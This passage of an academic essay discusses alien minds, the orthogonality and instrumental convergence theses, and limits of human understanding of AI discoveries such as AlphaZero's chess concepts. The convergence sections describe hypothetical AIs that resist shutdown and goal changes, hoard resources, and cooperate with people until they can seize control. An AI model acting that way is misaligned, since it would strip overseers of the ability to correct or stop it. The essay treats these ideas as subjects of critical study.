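An octopus is one of the less difficult cases. Yampolskiy reproduces a version of Yudkowsky's map that puts all biological life in a small circle, so octopuses are closer to people than most possible machines are. Shanahan calls the octopus only mildly exotic, because a diver can follow it, look it in the eye and offer it objects. In 2022 the UK Parliament recognised octopuses as sentient, after a report concluded with high confidence that they met seven of its eight criteria for sentience.

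A firm is harder to place. Its employees all lie inside Yudkowsky's human dot, but the firm as a whole can behave unlike any of them. A tobacco company might go on selling cigarettes even if every employee would rather people stopped smoking. One of the classifications Yampolskiy collects has a category for this, the "mindplex", a set of cooperating units that are each minds themselves. On Yudkowsky's map, a firm might belong among the optimisation processes that are not minds. Its letters and contracts are in ordinary human language, but on Shanahan's graph it probably has no capacity for consciousness, because a visitor can meet its staff but not the firm itself.

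A Go program can start with only the rules and improve by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. *Behaviourism's revenge* observes that for most of the history of AI, the most impressive machines succeeded by being unhuman, as Deep Blue did with a brute-force search that no person could imitate. The self-play program continues that tradition. It would be near zero on both of Shanahan's axes, and it is far from the human dot if it counts as a mind at all. But strange methods don't have to come with strange goals, since the program's goal is to win at Go, which a child can understand.

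A language model trained on human text poses the opposite difficulty, because its output looks familiar but its mechanism does not. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast collection of writing. Further training makes it follow instructions and avoid answers that human raters dislike. Shanahan argues that such a system plays a set of characters at once, all consistent with the conversation so far. If a user reruns the conversation from an earlier point, a different character may answer. He describes the behaviour as very human-like on the surface but "radically exotic" underneath. A model that only exchanges text has no body and shares no world with its users, so in his view nobody can arrange an encounter with it. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) puts these systems at the very edge of the void. On Shanahan's horizontal axis, they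 rank high for behaviour and low for mechanism.

### Whether human text makes a human-like mind

The low reading would matter less if training on human text also gave a system something like human judgement. There is some evidence that it does. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) tests language models on decisions taken from science fiction, including one about a machine that turns everything into paperclips. It reports that systems with general knowledge of the world also acquire common sense, and that this makes the paperclip case unlikely. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), David Thorstad tried a similar case on GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model. He asked it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible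 moral reasons.

These tests show that the models can identify what people would approve of. They are weaker evidence about what the models would do with real power, because human writing is full of the approved answers and a system that only imitated that writing would pass. The benchmark's analysis also suggests that common sense would not be enough. When a language model sorted the reasons for bad decisions by the machines in the stories, a lack of common sense accounted for 3.7%, misread instructions for 14.8%, and cold calculation of the greatest good for 14.6%.

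The opposing case rests mainly on how the systems are made. People learn language by using it with others in a shared world, and human language grew out of the needs of animals that had to survive. A language model learns from text alone. Shanahan notes that putting one into a robot reverses the natural order, because the language comes before the body, and that the body still has no biological needs. Companies also train language models on mathematics and programming problems by rewarding correct answers, however the model reaches them. This training is closer to self-play than to imitation.

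An experiment with pictures gives some support to each side. In *Generative AI Space and the Mental Imagery of Alien Minds*, Wolfram asked a network that draws pictures from descriptions for a cat in a party hat. The network has nearly a billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and represents each picture as a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Recognisable cats filled an "island" that took up roughly one part in 10<sup>600</sup> of that space's volume. Even at random points far from any named concept, many pictures contained human forms, which suggests that the training images had shaped the whole space. But when Wolfram mixed more and more randomness into the weights, the cat dissolved into patterns that meant nothing to people. He calls the altered networks alien minds, though they could equally be damaged ones, since nothing shows that they were good at anything. The experiment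 shows that training produced the human-likeness and that later changes could remove it.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, acknowledged that a mind copied directly from a human brain might inherit human motives, but warned that the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. A language model gets only what people wrote down. Tests so far suggest that it inherits human knowledge, including knowledge of morality, but they do not show whether it inherits human goals.

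### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined" with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence's only final goal could therefore be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. The thesis takes its name from geometry, where orthogonal axes are at right angles, so a point can move along one without moving along the other.

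Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Discussions of the thesis often distinguish a weak form, that such minds are possible, from a strong form, that intelligence does not favour one goal over another even in practice. If the strong form is true, someone able to build a highly intelligent agent could give it a strange goal as easily as a kind one, apart from the work of specifying the goal. Bostrom states only the weak form, and he says in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy. He adds that a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to build in than human values, because human values are complicated.

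*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to keep organisms alive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and values are part of its intelligence from the start. This is a reasonable objection to the strong form as applied to animals. It has little force against the weak form, because engineers can choose what a learning machine needs. For example, engineers gave the Go program the goal of winning at Go, and that goal shaped its skills.

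*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) proposes a broader definition of intelligence that includes working out which goals are worth pursuing. By that definition, a brilliant planner devoted to counting sand would be less intelligent than it looked. But it would be just as good at achieving its goal, and Bostrom chose the narrow definition because he wanted to predict what machines would do. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* suggests avoiding the dispute by replacing "intelligence" with "efficiency".

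### The moral realist's objection

Moral realists hold that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. *Against Coercion* (2026) draws a hopeful conclusion from this view. If moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, an AI could discover them as it would a theorem. An AI that was a genuine moral agent would then adopt the true values, whether or not its designers wanted it to.

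The argument works only if moral truths exist, a sufficiently intelligent mind would find them, and finding them would change what that mind wants. Bostrom replies that the orthogonality thesis can hold even if moral truths exist. David Hume held that belief alone never moves anyone to act without some desire. If so, a machine could know that an act was wrong and not care. Even if Hume was wrong, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override what it knew. It might also be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty people use to grasp moral truths.

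Bostrom uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he never minds pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational, but such a man could still plan his week perfectly.

*Against Coercion* concedes that moral agents can break moral laws, and its conclusion covers only machines that are moral agents. A company could build a very capable planner that is not a moral agent. The realist's machine would also be a strange success for alignment, because it would disregard its designers' intentions if they conflicted with the moral truth.

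### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom, building on work by Stephen Omohundro, argues that people can predict some of what an unfamiliar machine will do even if its intelligence does not determine its goals. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate steps make success more likely for a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to take them.

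Suppose one machine's final goal is to cure a disease, another's is to calculate digits of pi and a third's is to count grains of sand. None of these goals includes the machine's own survival, but a machine cannot pursue its goal once it is switched off, so each has a reason to keep running. Each also has a reason to stop people from changing its final goal, because the second machine, for example, would calculate fewer digits of pi if its goal were changed. More computing power, better technology and more intelligence would help all three.

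An agent with a modest goal may still keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could count them again and again in case it had made a mistake. Each check is worth less than the last, but if the agent can get more resources at no loss and has nothing better to do, it has a reason to keep acquiring them.

All of these tendencies have exceptions. A program that can copy itself may accept the loss of one copy. An agent might change its own goals so that others can trust its promises. Intelligence also takes resources to maintain, and a young sea squirt digests part of its brain after it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself for life. An agent with strong rivals might find no resources left to take. Bostrom therefore worries mainly about a superintelligence without serious rivals. If its goal were to calculate digits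 of pi, it might cooperate with people while that produced more digits, and turn on them once it expected to produce more without them.

Thorstad argues that this reasoning has two gaps. First, an agent will not necessarily pursue everything that would help it reach a goal. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Second, an agent that pursues power may not pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Most people want some money, but very few want to rule the world. To predict disaster, one must show that many intelligent agents would seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to prove mathematically that most reward functions favour keeping one's options open, but Thorstad argues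 that this result does not establish the stronger claim.

Slight misalignment is not enough to close these gaps. Thorstad's example is a system that places a little too much value on people drinking green tea. Whether a misaligned agent would disempower people depends on whether its other values still restrain it as the stakes rise. Suppose an agent gives a value of 1 to every trillion digits of pi and a value of minus 1,000 to disempowering humanity. If seizing control would gain it ten trillion digits, it leaves people alone. If it could turn a planet into computers and gain a million trillion digits, their value outweighs its concern for people, and it seizes control. Thorstad calls this "rapid swamping". It could not happen to an agent that gave digits of pi a total value of at most 500, however many it could calculate.

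Training can produce unintended goals. In one experiment, an agent learned to open chests with keys, but in a new environment full of keys it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that the system was very simple, and that training on a broad range of situations makes such mistakes rarer and smaller. He also points to the moral understanding of language models. But he rightly argues that an agent can know that power is useful without seeking it, and by the same reasoning a model can know that an act is wrong and still do it.

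*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a more cautious conclusion. If agents with most possible final goals tend to seek power, and intelligence does not guarantee any particular goal, then nobody should be extremely confident before deployment that a new agent will not seek power. "Most possible goals" has the same weakness as "most possible minds", since developers do not choose goals at random. But developers cannot yet tell which goals their training has produced, so the call for caution still holds despite Thorstad's objection, though a prediction of catastrophe does not.

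## Whether some truths are beyond human understanding

Even if developers knew a machine's goals exactly, they might not understand its discoveries. Suppose again that an AI system finds a rule for predicting which viral shells get past the immune system. The rule might be that shells without a certain protein always get through, which nobody had noticed but any biologist would understand at once. Or the rule might be a formula with ten million terms. Biologists could confirm its predictions on new shells but not see why they were correct. Or the rule might depend on a property that no human can conceive of. Nobody can give an example of such a property, because that would require conceiving of it.

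Truths can be difficult for people to grasp in three increasing degrees. Some results are undiscovered, but people would readily understand them once found. People can check other results but not follow them, as already happens in mathematics. The most difficult truths would be those that people cannot conceive, and philosophers dispute whether any exist.

### A proof too long to read

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which $a^2+b^2=c^2$. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether it is possible to colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that it is impossible. Such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for those from 1 to 7,825.

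A person could confirm the claim about 7,824 by hand. The numbers up to that point contain 9,465 triples, so someone given the colouring who checked one triple a minute would finish in about 158 hours. The claim about 7,825 is much harder to confirm because it rules out every possible colouring, and the number of colourings has more than 2,300 digits. A computer program divided the problem into a million cases, divided those into billions of smaller ones, and showed that each leads to a contradiction. This took about two days on 800 processor cores.

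The resulting proof fills almost 200 terabytes. Reading it without a break, at 3,000 bytes a page and a page a minute, would take about 127,000 years. Heule and colleagues write that, to a human, such proofs are "a giant heap of random information".

People can follow the last step of the proof. In every suitable colouring of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour, and 625 and 7,800 have the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 cannot be either colour. But nobody can follow why those four numbers must be coloured this way, because the only known reason is the enormous search.

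Mathematicians do not have to trust the program that did the search, because a separate program can check every step of the proof. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check, using a program that mathematicians had proved correct. That check took about seven years of processor time. The theorem still depends on the problem having been translated correctly into logic, but the program that did the translation is only 19 lines long, so a person can read it.

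Heule and colleagues leave open whether the result has a proof short enough for people to read and follow. They also mention that there may be a breaking point for three colours, four colours and so on. If each of these cases were true but had only a gigantic proof, and the proofs grew fast enough, the statement that every number of colours has a breaking point might be true but impossible to prove from the usual axioms of mathematics.

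### Cognitive closure

Every step of the 200-terabyte proof is simple, but there are too many steps. A truth we could not conceive of would be out of reach even if it were short. The philosopher Colin McGinn called this cognitive closure in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts "cannot extend to a grasp of" that property, and closed to a theory if they cannot extend to an understanding of it.

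Closure depends on the kind of mind. A property closed to a rat may be open to a monkey, and the property of being an electron is presumably closed to a monkey. Electrons still exist, so closure does not make a property unreal or supernatural.

A closed mind may still notice that it is missing something. David Hume thought that every human idea is a copy of something a person has perceived. McGinn thinks Hume was wrong about people, but he imagines a mind that does work this way. It could never form the idea of an atom, because it could never perceive one. It could still watch water freeze and boil and wonder why, but it would never find out.

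McGinn thinks people cannot understand how the brain produces consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain must explain it, but that looking inward reveals only experiences, not their link to the brain. He also holds that people cannot form the concept of an experience they could never have, such as a bat's experience of echolocation. Since a full theory of how brains produce experience would have to give people that concept, he doubts they could grasp it.

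The feeling that a problem is deeply mysterious is weak evidence that it is insoluble. McGinn himself recalls that John Locke thought people would never have a true science of matter, because their ideas of matter come from the senses. Locke seems to have been wrong, since physicists formed the idea of an atom by reasoning about things they could see.

### Wolpert's case for human limits

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, the physicist David Wolpert (2022) makes a more general case that does not depend on any particular mystery. He asks about things that other minds could know but people cannot conceive. He excludes facts that people can conceive but never find out, such as the number of cells in a particular dinosaur. He also excludes the mathematical limits that Kurt Gödel discovered, since people can state and prove those.

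Wolpert begins by suggesting that, in evolutionary terms, "it is stupid to be smart". The brain uses more energy per gram than almost any other organ, and very few species have ever been good at abstract thought. He thinks the simplest explanation for this rarity is that abstract thought usually does an animal more harm than good.

One argument holds that evolution should supply only the mental abilities that help an animal in its way of life, and their side effects. Humans evolved as social omnivores in African forest and savanna. If a complete science requires an ability that neither helped them there nor was a side effect of one that did, humans would lack it. The argument is valid, but it does not show that a complete science requires any such ability.

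Wolpert then points out that every other species lacks some ability needed to understand the physical world fully, since human science contains things that no member of that species can understand. He infers from these billions of cases that humans very probably lack some such ability too.

Wolpert's last premise concerns language. Every mathematical proof is a finite series of statements, and every statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. Physical theories and human language take the same form. Language developed for everyday purposes such as conversation around a campfire, so Wolpert finds it suspicious that its form should also suit the deepest structure of reality. An ant that understood the world only through scent trails might likewise believe that scent trails could describe all of it.

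Wolpert concludes that people may be unable to imagine some mental tools as basic as the idea of a question. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, has no answers about the physical world and no idea what a question is. Tools such as writing and computers have hugely extended people's original abilities, but Wolpert doubts that they have added any wholly new kind of ability.

One objection is that Wolpert's argument is itself a series of English sentences, so if it is right, it may miss something that would refute it. He accepts this but says it is no reason to reject the argument. Mathematicians trust their theorems even though they cannot prove, from within their usual system, that the system is free of contradictions. Another objection is that truths nobody can conceive make no difference to anyone. Wolpert replies that they might have large effects. Some events that people call random,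 or constants of physics that they call arbitrary, might make sense to a more able mind.

### From other species to humans

Wolpert admits that his inference from other species is crude. He compares it to Laplace's law of succession, a formula for the chance that the next case will be like all the earlier ones. If $n$ cases have all turned out the same way, the chance that the next one will too is

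$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After three species with gaps in their understanding, the chance that the next species has gaps too is 4/5. After a billion such species, the odds are about a billion to one.

The same calculation can give absurd results. No other species does algebra, so the formula would give odds of about a billion to one that humans don't either. It assumes that nothing sets the next case apart from the earlier ones, but humans differ from other animals in exactly the abilities at issue. It also treats related species as separate evidence, even though thousands of beetle species lack algebra because they all inherited much the same small brain.

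In another statistical argument, Wolpert notes that the range of mental abilities across all species has grown over evolutionary history. If the trend continues, future organisms will have abilities that no living species has. This argument is more plausible, but a new ability does not necessarily let its owner understand a truth that was beyond understanding before. No person can catch a moth in the dark by listening for echoes, as a bat can, yet people understand echolocation well enough to build sonar.

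The comparison with animals therefore shows that such limits are possible and that a mind might not notice them, but not that humans probably have them. In an extract from his essay on the Santa Fe Institute website, Wolpert suspects that his dog cannot imagine that the metal can holding its food is made from rocks. The dog does not seem troubled by this. Simon Saunders, a philosopher of physics, fears that there are no good arguments for unknowable facts, but in IAI's *Thinking Without Limits* he calls the comparison with animals perhaps the best one.

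The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to McGinn's use of the comparison because a monkey cannot understand a question about electrons, let alone the answer, while people can understand the questions that McGinn says they will never answer. In a 2016 paper listed in PhilArchive's *Results for 'cognitive closure'*, Erhan Demircioglu replies that animals also have limits unrelated to language, and that these are enough for the comparison. Dennett's objection is weaker against Wolpert, who worries about truths for which people do not even have the question.

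### Concepts as shortcuts

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Wolfram suggests what a more able mind might have that people lack. He starts by distinguishing processes whose outcomes can be predicted by a shortcut from those whose outcomes can't. Astronomers can calculate the date of an eclipse centuries ahead without working out where the Moon will be on every day until then. For some other processes, the only general way to learn what they will do is to run them step by step. Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility.

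One of his examples starts with a row of black and white squares. A fixed rule determines the colour of each square in the next row from the colours of three squares in the row above. Some rules produce a pattern so irregular that nobody knows how to find the colour of the middle square in the billionth row without working through the earlier rows. For most such patterns, nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, although computer scientists have proved that some other calculations cannot be shortened much.

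Wolfram argues that processes without an overall shortcut still contain an endless supply of "pockets of reducibility", or regularities that let a mind predict something about the outcome without following every step. Minds use these regularities through concepts. A person who recognises a rock can predict that it will sink in a pond without tracking any of its atoms. The word "rock" leaves out nearly everything about the object except what helps with such predictions.

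A larger brain could hold more of these concepts at once. Human languages have roughly 30,000 common words, and Wolfram asks whether a bigger brain might use millions. Adults can keep about five to seven items in mind at a time, and a bigger brain might have more of this working memory. It could then follow longer chains of abstraction and spot resemblances between distant fields that no single person has time to learn, though it still couldn't take a shortcut where none exists.

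These are guesses, since nobody has built a scaled-up human brain, and Wolfram does not claim to know how many concepts would be useful. But he points out that artificial neural networks already sort their inputs into what can amount to millions of categories, most of which have no name in any human language. A category without a name may still be conceivable. People had no word for the electron until the 1890s, and they learned to use the concept once they had a reason to. Wolfram finds that most higher abstractions stop seeming strange once he understands them, though he thinks some may need a more capable brain.

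### Humans as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch denies that any truth is inconceivable to people. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he calls humans "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that any mind can understand.

Deutsch's argument draws on the theory of computation. In the 1930s Alan Turing described a simple machine that, given the right program and enough time and memory, can carry out any calculation that a more complicated computer can, though perhaps more slowly. Deutsch extended the idea to physics in 1985 by arguing that a universal computer could simulate any finite physical system as accurately as anyone likes. Brains, aliens and future AIs are all finite physical systems, so a universal computer could do whatever any of them does. A person with a pencil and enough paper and patience can carry out any step that a computer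 can.

Deutsch makes a similar claim about explanation. People explain things by guessing at causes and criticising the guesses, and he thinks there is no limit to what this process can explain. On this view, humans crossed a threshold that other animals did not, and there is no higher one. Other minds may be faster or remember more, but people can make up the difference with tools. If Deutsch is right, the limits of other species are not evidence that human understanding is limited.

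He also argues that belief in an inexplicable part of reality is a bad explanation. If people could understand everything inside some boundary and nothing outside it, but things outside affected things inside, then he says they would not really understand the inside either, and might as well say that the gods were responsible. This goes too far, because people can understand part of the world quite well without knowing what lies beneath it. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses without knowing about gravity, and chemists explained a great deal before anyone knew what an atomic nucleus contained.

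The weakest step in Deutsch's argument is from calculation to explanation. A spreadsheet program can be universal in Turing's sense, but it does not explain anything. A person who worked through a superintelligence's program with a pencil might understand as little of its thoughts as Searle's imagined man understood of his Chinese symbols. Deutsch needs a separate argument that human explanation has no limits, because the mathematics of computation does not show this.

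Deutsch's claim about physics could also be wrong. If reality had some feature that no finite string of symbols could describe, as Wolpert suggests, a universal computer could not simulate it. Physicists have found no clear example, though Wolpert would answer that people might be unable to recognise one.

### Time and memory

Even if Deutsch is right about what people could understand in principle, universality does not limit how long it would take. The fastest supercomputers perform about a billion billion calculations a second. A person doing one calculation a second would need about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, to do what such a computer does in one second.

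Memory causes a similar problem. Wolfram points out that general computation can require unlimited time and storage, while a brain has a fixed number of neurons. A person can write down a million facts but still think about only a few of them together. Understanding an argument usually means seeing how its parts support one another, so writing down an explanation does not help much if it has a thousand interdependent parts that no one can group into larger units.

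Deutsch answers that people can use computers for the long calculations and may one day add speed and memory to their own brains. However, computers often produce results that people can check but not follow, as with the Pythagorean triples. Adding to the brain would go further, but the mind that understood the result would no longer be a present-day human mind. Similarly, a mouse with enough additions to its brain might learn algebra, but this would not prove that mice can understand algebra.

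Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, defend a version of Deutsch's optimism that does not depend on universality. They distinguish the bare brain from a brain with tools, including instruments, mathematics and other people. In The Conversation's *Human intelligence*, Boudry gives the example of ultraviolet light, which people cannot see but can detect with instruments. New tools combine with old ones without any obvious end. *The end of science?* therefore argues that anyone who claims a problem is forever beyond people should have to show that no possible combination of tools would bring people closer to solving it.

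Nobody could meet that demand, because nobody can survey all possible tools. But the pessimists' failure to prove a limit is not evidence that no limit exists. The history of science gives the optimists some support, since tools have repeatedly taken people past limits that once looked permanent. It cannot show that tools will always do so, because people would not have recorded their failure to find a truth they could not conceive of.

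### Picturing and representing

Nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, but anyone can work out that it has 16 corners, because a square has 4, an ordinary cube has 8, and each extra dimension doubles the number. People can therefore represent something, meaning describe it accurately in a form they can use, without being able to picture it.

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) argue against McGinn by distinguishing two kinds of closure. They call a mind representationally closed to a property if it could never produce a true theory of that property, and psychologically closed to a theory if it could never grasp that theory intuitively, even when presented with it. A mind can be closed in either way without being closed in the other. Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre, is easy to grasp but false. In quantum mechanics,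 a particle can be in a superposition, which popular accounts describe as being in two places at once. Perhaps no one can imagine this, but physicists can write down the equation and predict the results of experiments.

Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn shows at most that people will never find the true theory of consciousness intuitive, not that they could never write it down and test it. This is a strong objection to McGinn, whose main evidence is how baffling the problem feels. They acknowledge that the objection does not prove that no truths are beyond the human mind.

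The distinction also weakens Wolpert's argument about language. He imagines a mathematics whose proofs are infinitely long, or whose statements are not strings of symbols, and says that people could only point at such things from outside. But mathematicians already use finite strings of symbols to prove facts about infinite sets. Pointing may be enough to learn a good deal, even if not everything.

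Quantum mechanics and the proof about Pythagorean triples are hard to understand for different reasons. The basic equation of quantum mechanics fits on one line, but its meaning is strange. The proof has no strange steps, but nobody could live long enough to read them all. Time and better teaching can make a strange idea familiar, but a long proof stays long unless someone finds a shorter one, which even a superintelligence could not do if none existed.

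### Understanding what a machine finds

Even if Deutsch is right, a company that had to decide this month whether to publish a machine's discovery would have to do so without understanding it if that understanding would take a thousand years of study. Whether people could in principle understand every truth matters mainly in the long run, while results that people can check but not follow matter as soon as machines produce them.

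In an essay in Prospect, the astronomer Martin Rees imagines a machine that calculates the properties of millions of candidate materials and finds a recipe for a long-sought superconductor, one that carries electricity without loss at room temperature. Chemists could make the material and measure its resistance even if nobody knew why the recipe worked. Rees concludes that computing something is different from comprehending it, and he suspects that some truths about nature are too complex for unaided human brains.

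A test of this kind settles only the question that someone thought to ask. In mathematics that may be enough, since a checked proof establishes its theorem completely. In biology, a thousand successful trials of the ten-million-term formula would show that it worked on shells like those in the trials, but not that it also worked on a deadly virus. A biologist who understood why the formula worked might see at once that it did. Someone who wanted to use it on the virus could simply try it without understanding it.

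Truths that people cannot conceive might matter in the same way. A dog can eat from a can without knowing what metal is, and people might likewise use a device that relied on a property they could not conceive. A machine might also offer a simplified explanation, and Wolfram expects that a bigger brain could usually produce a rough one that people could follow. But he compares those people to a dog that listens to a conversation about philosophy and catches only an occasional "sit" or "fetch". They would have no independent way to tell whether the explanation left out the dangerous part.

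## What AI systems have discovered and how much of it people understood

The rule about viral shells is imaginary, but AI systems have made real discoveries in games, physics and mathematics. People soon understood some of them. They can check others, such as the 200-terabyte proof, but cannot follow them. Nobody has identified a discovery that people cannot conceive of, though such a discovery would be hard to recognise.

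### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search then follows the promising moves further ahead, and AlphaZero plays the one that comes out best. Experts who studied its games noticed habits such as advancing pawns near the edges of the board, but experts tend to notice patterns they can already describe. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside the network for ideas that human players did not have.

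They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can teach another and that helps with some task. At the layer they mainly studied, the network turns each chess position into 16,384 numbers. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that a position contains more of the concept the further it lies in that direction. To find a concept, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with a line that it had examined and rejected, and solved

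$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every } t \le T$$

Here $v$ is the direction, $z_t^+$ is the list of numbers after $t$ steps of the chosen line, $z_t^-$ is the same for the rejected line, and $T$ is the length of the line. The product $v \cdot z$ measures how much of the concept a position contains. If AlphaZero chose a line because it made White's pieces more active, for example, the positions in that line should score higher for activity at every step than those in the rejected line. If a plan is meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, and keeping it small removes information unrelated to the concept.

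The method worked well on ideas people already had. For simple facts about which pieces were on the board, the condition held in 95% to 99% of new examples, and ten examples were often enough to find the direction. The condition held only about three quarters of the time for a more varied set of features from Stockfish, another chess program.

Many of the directions found this way would be familiar ideas or quirks of a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They then checked whether each concept could help an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions where the concept mattered. They trained this version on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

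To test for novelty, Schut and colleagues fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. AlphaZero's positions varied in 8,269 independent directions and the human ones in 7,857, which suggests that AlphaZero's games contained something the human games lacked. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, and fewer than two in a hundred of the original candidates survived both tests.

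Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The percentages that Schut and colleagues report correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
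| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The fourth player improved by only one puzzle, and the new puzzles may not have been exactly as hard as the old ones. All four studied AlphaZero's moves, so the scores do not show how much they would have gained from practice alone. The scores may also understate how much the players understood, because only AlphaZero's own move counted as correct, and the players often mentioned it in their notes before choosing another.

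In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the good one. The pawn advance left Black's king less safe. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn advance. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move clever and explained in ordinary chess terms why it worked. The grandmaster's score on puzzles about this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

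Another concept involved gaining space instead of winning back lost material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one such puzzle before being taught the concept, but missed AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle after the teaching. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players rely on rules AlphaZero never learned, such as getting the king to safety early.

People could therefore understand at least some of AlphaZero's new ideas once they saw them. The study cannot show that people could understand all of them, because it selected concepts that were easy to teach to another neural network. The rejected candidates probably included a lot of noise and many familiar ideas, but some may have been real ideas that are hard to learn. The method would also miss any concept that does not correspond to a single direction.

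### How Go players changed

In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. In the second game it played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line. David Silver, who was there with DeepMind's team, recalls in Dharna, Lu and colleagues' *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that players thought the operator might have made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and Silver says the move is now part of ordinary Go knowledge.

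Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days by playing against itself. It rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. According to Silver, top players now study and use these new sequences.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. Human decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had made before, and those moves became more closely linked to good play.

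The programs may have encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore. But a player who memorised a program's openings would also make better and more unusual moves, especially when another program judged the moves. The study is good evidence that people can use a machine's discoveries, but weaker evidence that they understand them.

### Experiments that physicists did not design

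The physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues have built several programs that design experiments. One of the earliest, MELVIN, produced arrangements of optical equipment that took the researchers days or weeks to understand, according to Scientific American. Once they understood one of its solutions, they could immediately generalise it. A later program, THESEUS, produced results they could understand almost at once.

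Another program, PyTheus, found a new way to entangle particles. Entangled particles share a single quantum state, even when they are far apart. In the early 1990s Anton Zeilinger and colleagues proposed a method for entangling two particles that had never interacted. It starts with two entangled pairs and combines one particle from each, which leaves the other two entangled. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* reports that Krenn's student Soren Arlt used PyTheus to look for the best way to do this. The program's design looked nothing like Zeilinger's, and Krenn was convinced that it was wrong. But it was simpler, and it used an effect from a separate area of optics. Krenn's team confirmed mathematically that the design should work, and in December 2024 a team in China built it and found that it did.

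The most ambitious of these searches concerned gravitational waves, the ripples in space-time produced by events such as collisions between black holes. The LIGO detectors send laser light along two four-kilometre arms and look for changes in length smaller than the width of a proton. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, searched for better detector layouts. Ten mirrors and beam splitters allow more than 100 million layouts, too many to examine one by one.

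They turned the search into a problem of adjusting numbers, starting with a grid of mirrors and beam splitters in which every distance, reflectivity and laser power was adjustable. A three-by-three grid had up to 187 settings. Making a mirror completely transparent has the same effect as removing it, so a series of small adjustments could turn one layout into another. Their program, Urania, began with thousands of versions of the grid, many with random settings. It repeatedly adjusted the settings to make a simulated detector more sensitive, and removed parts that made no difference. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

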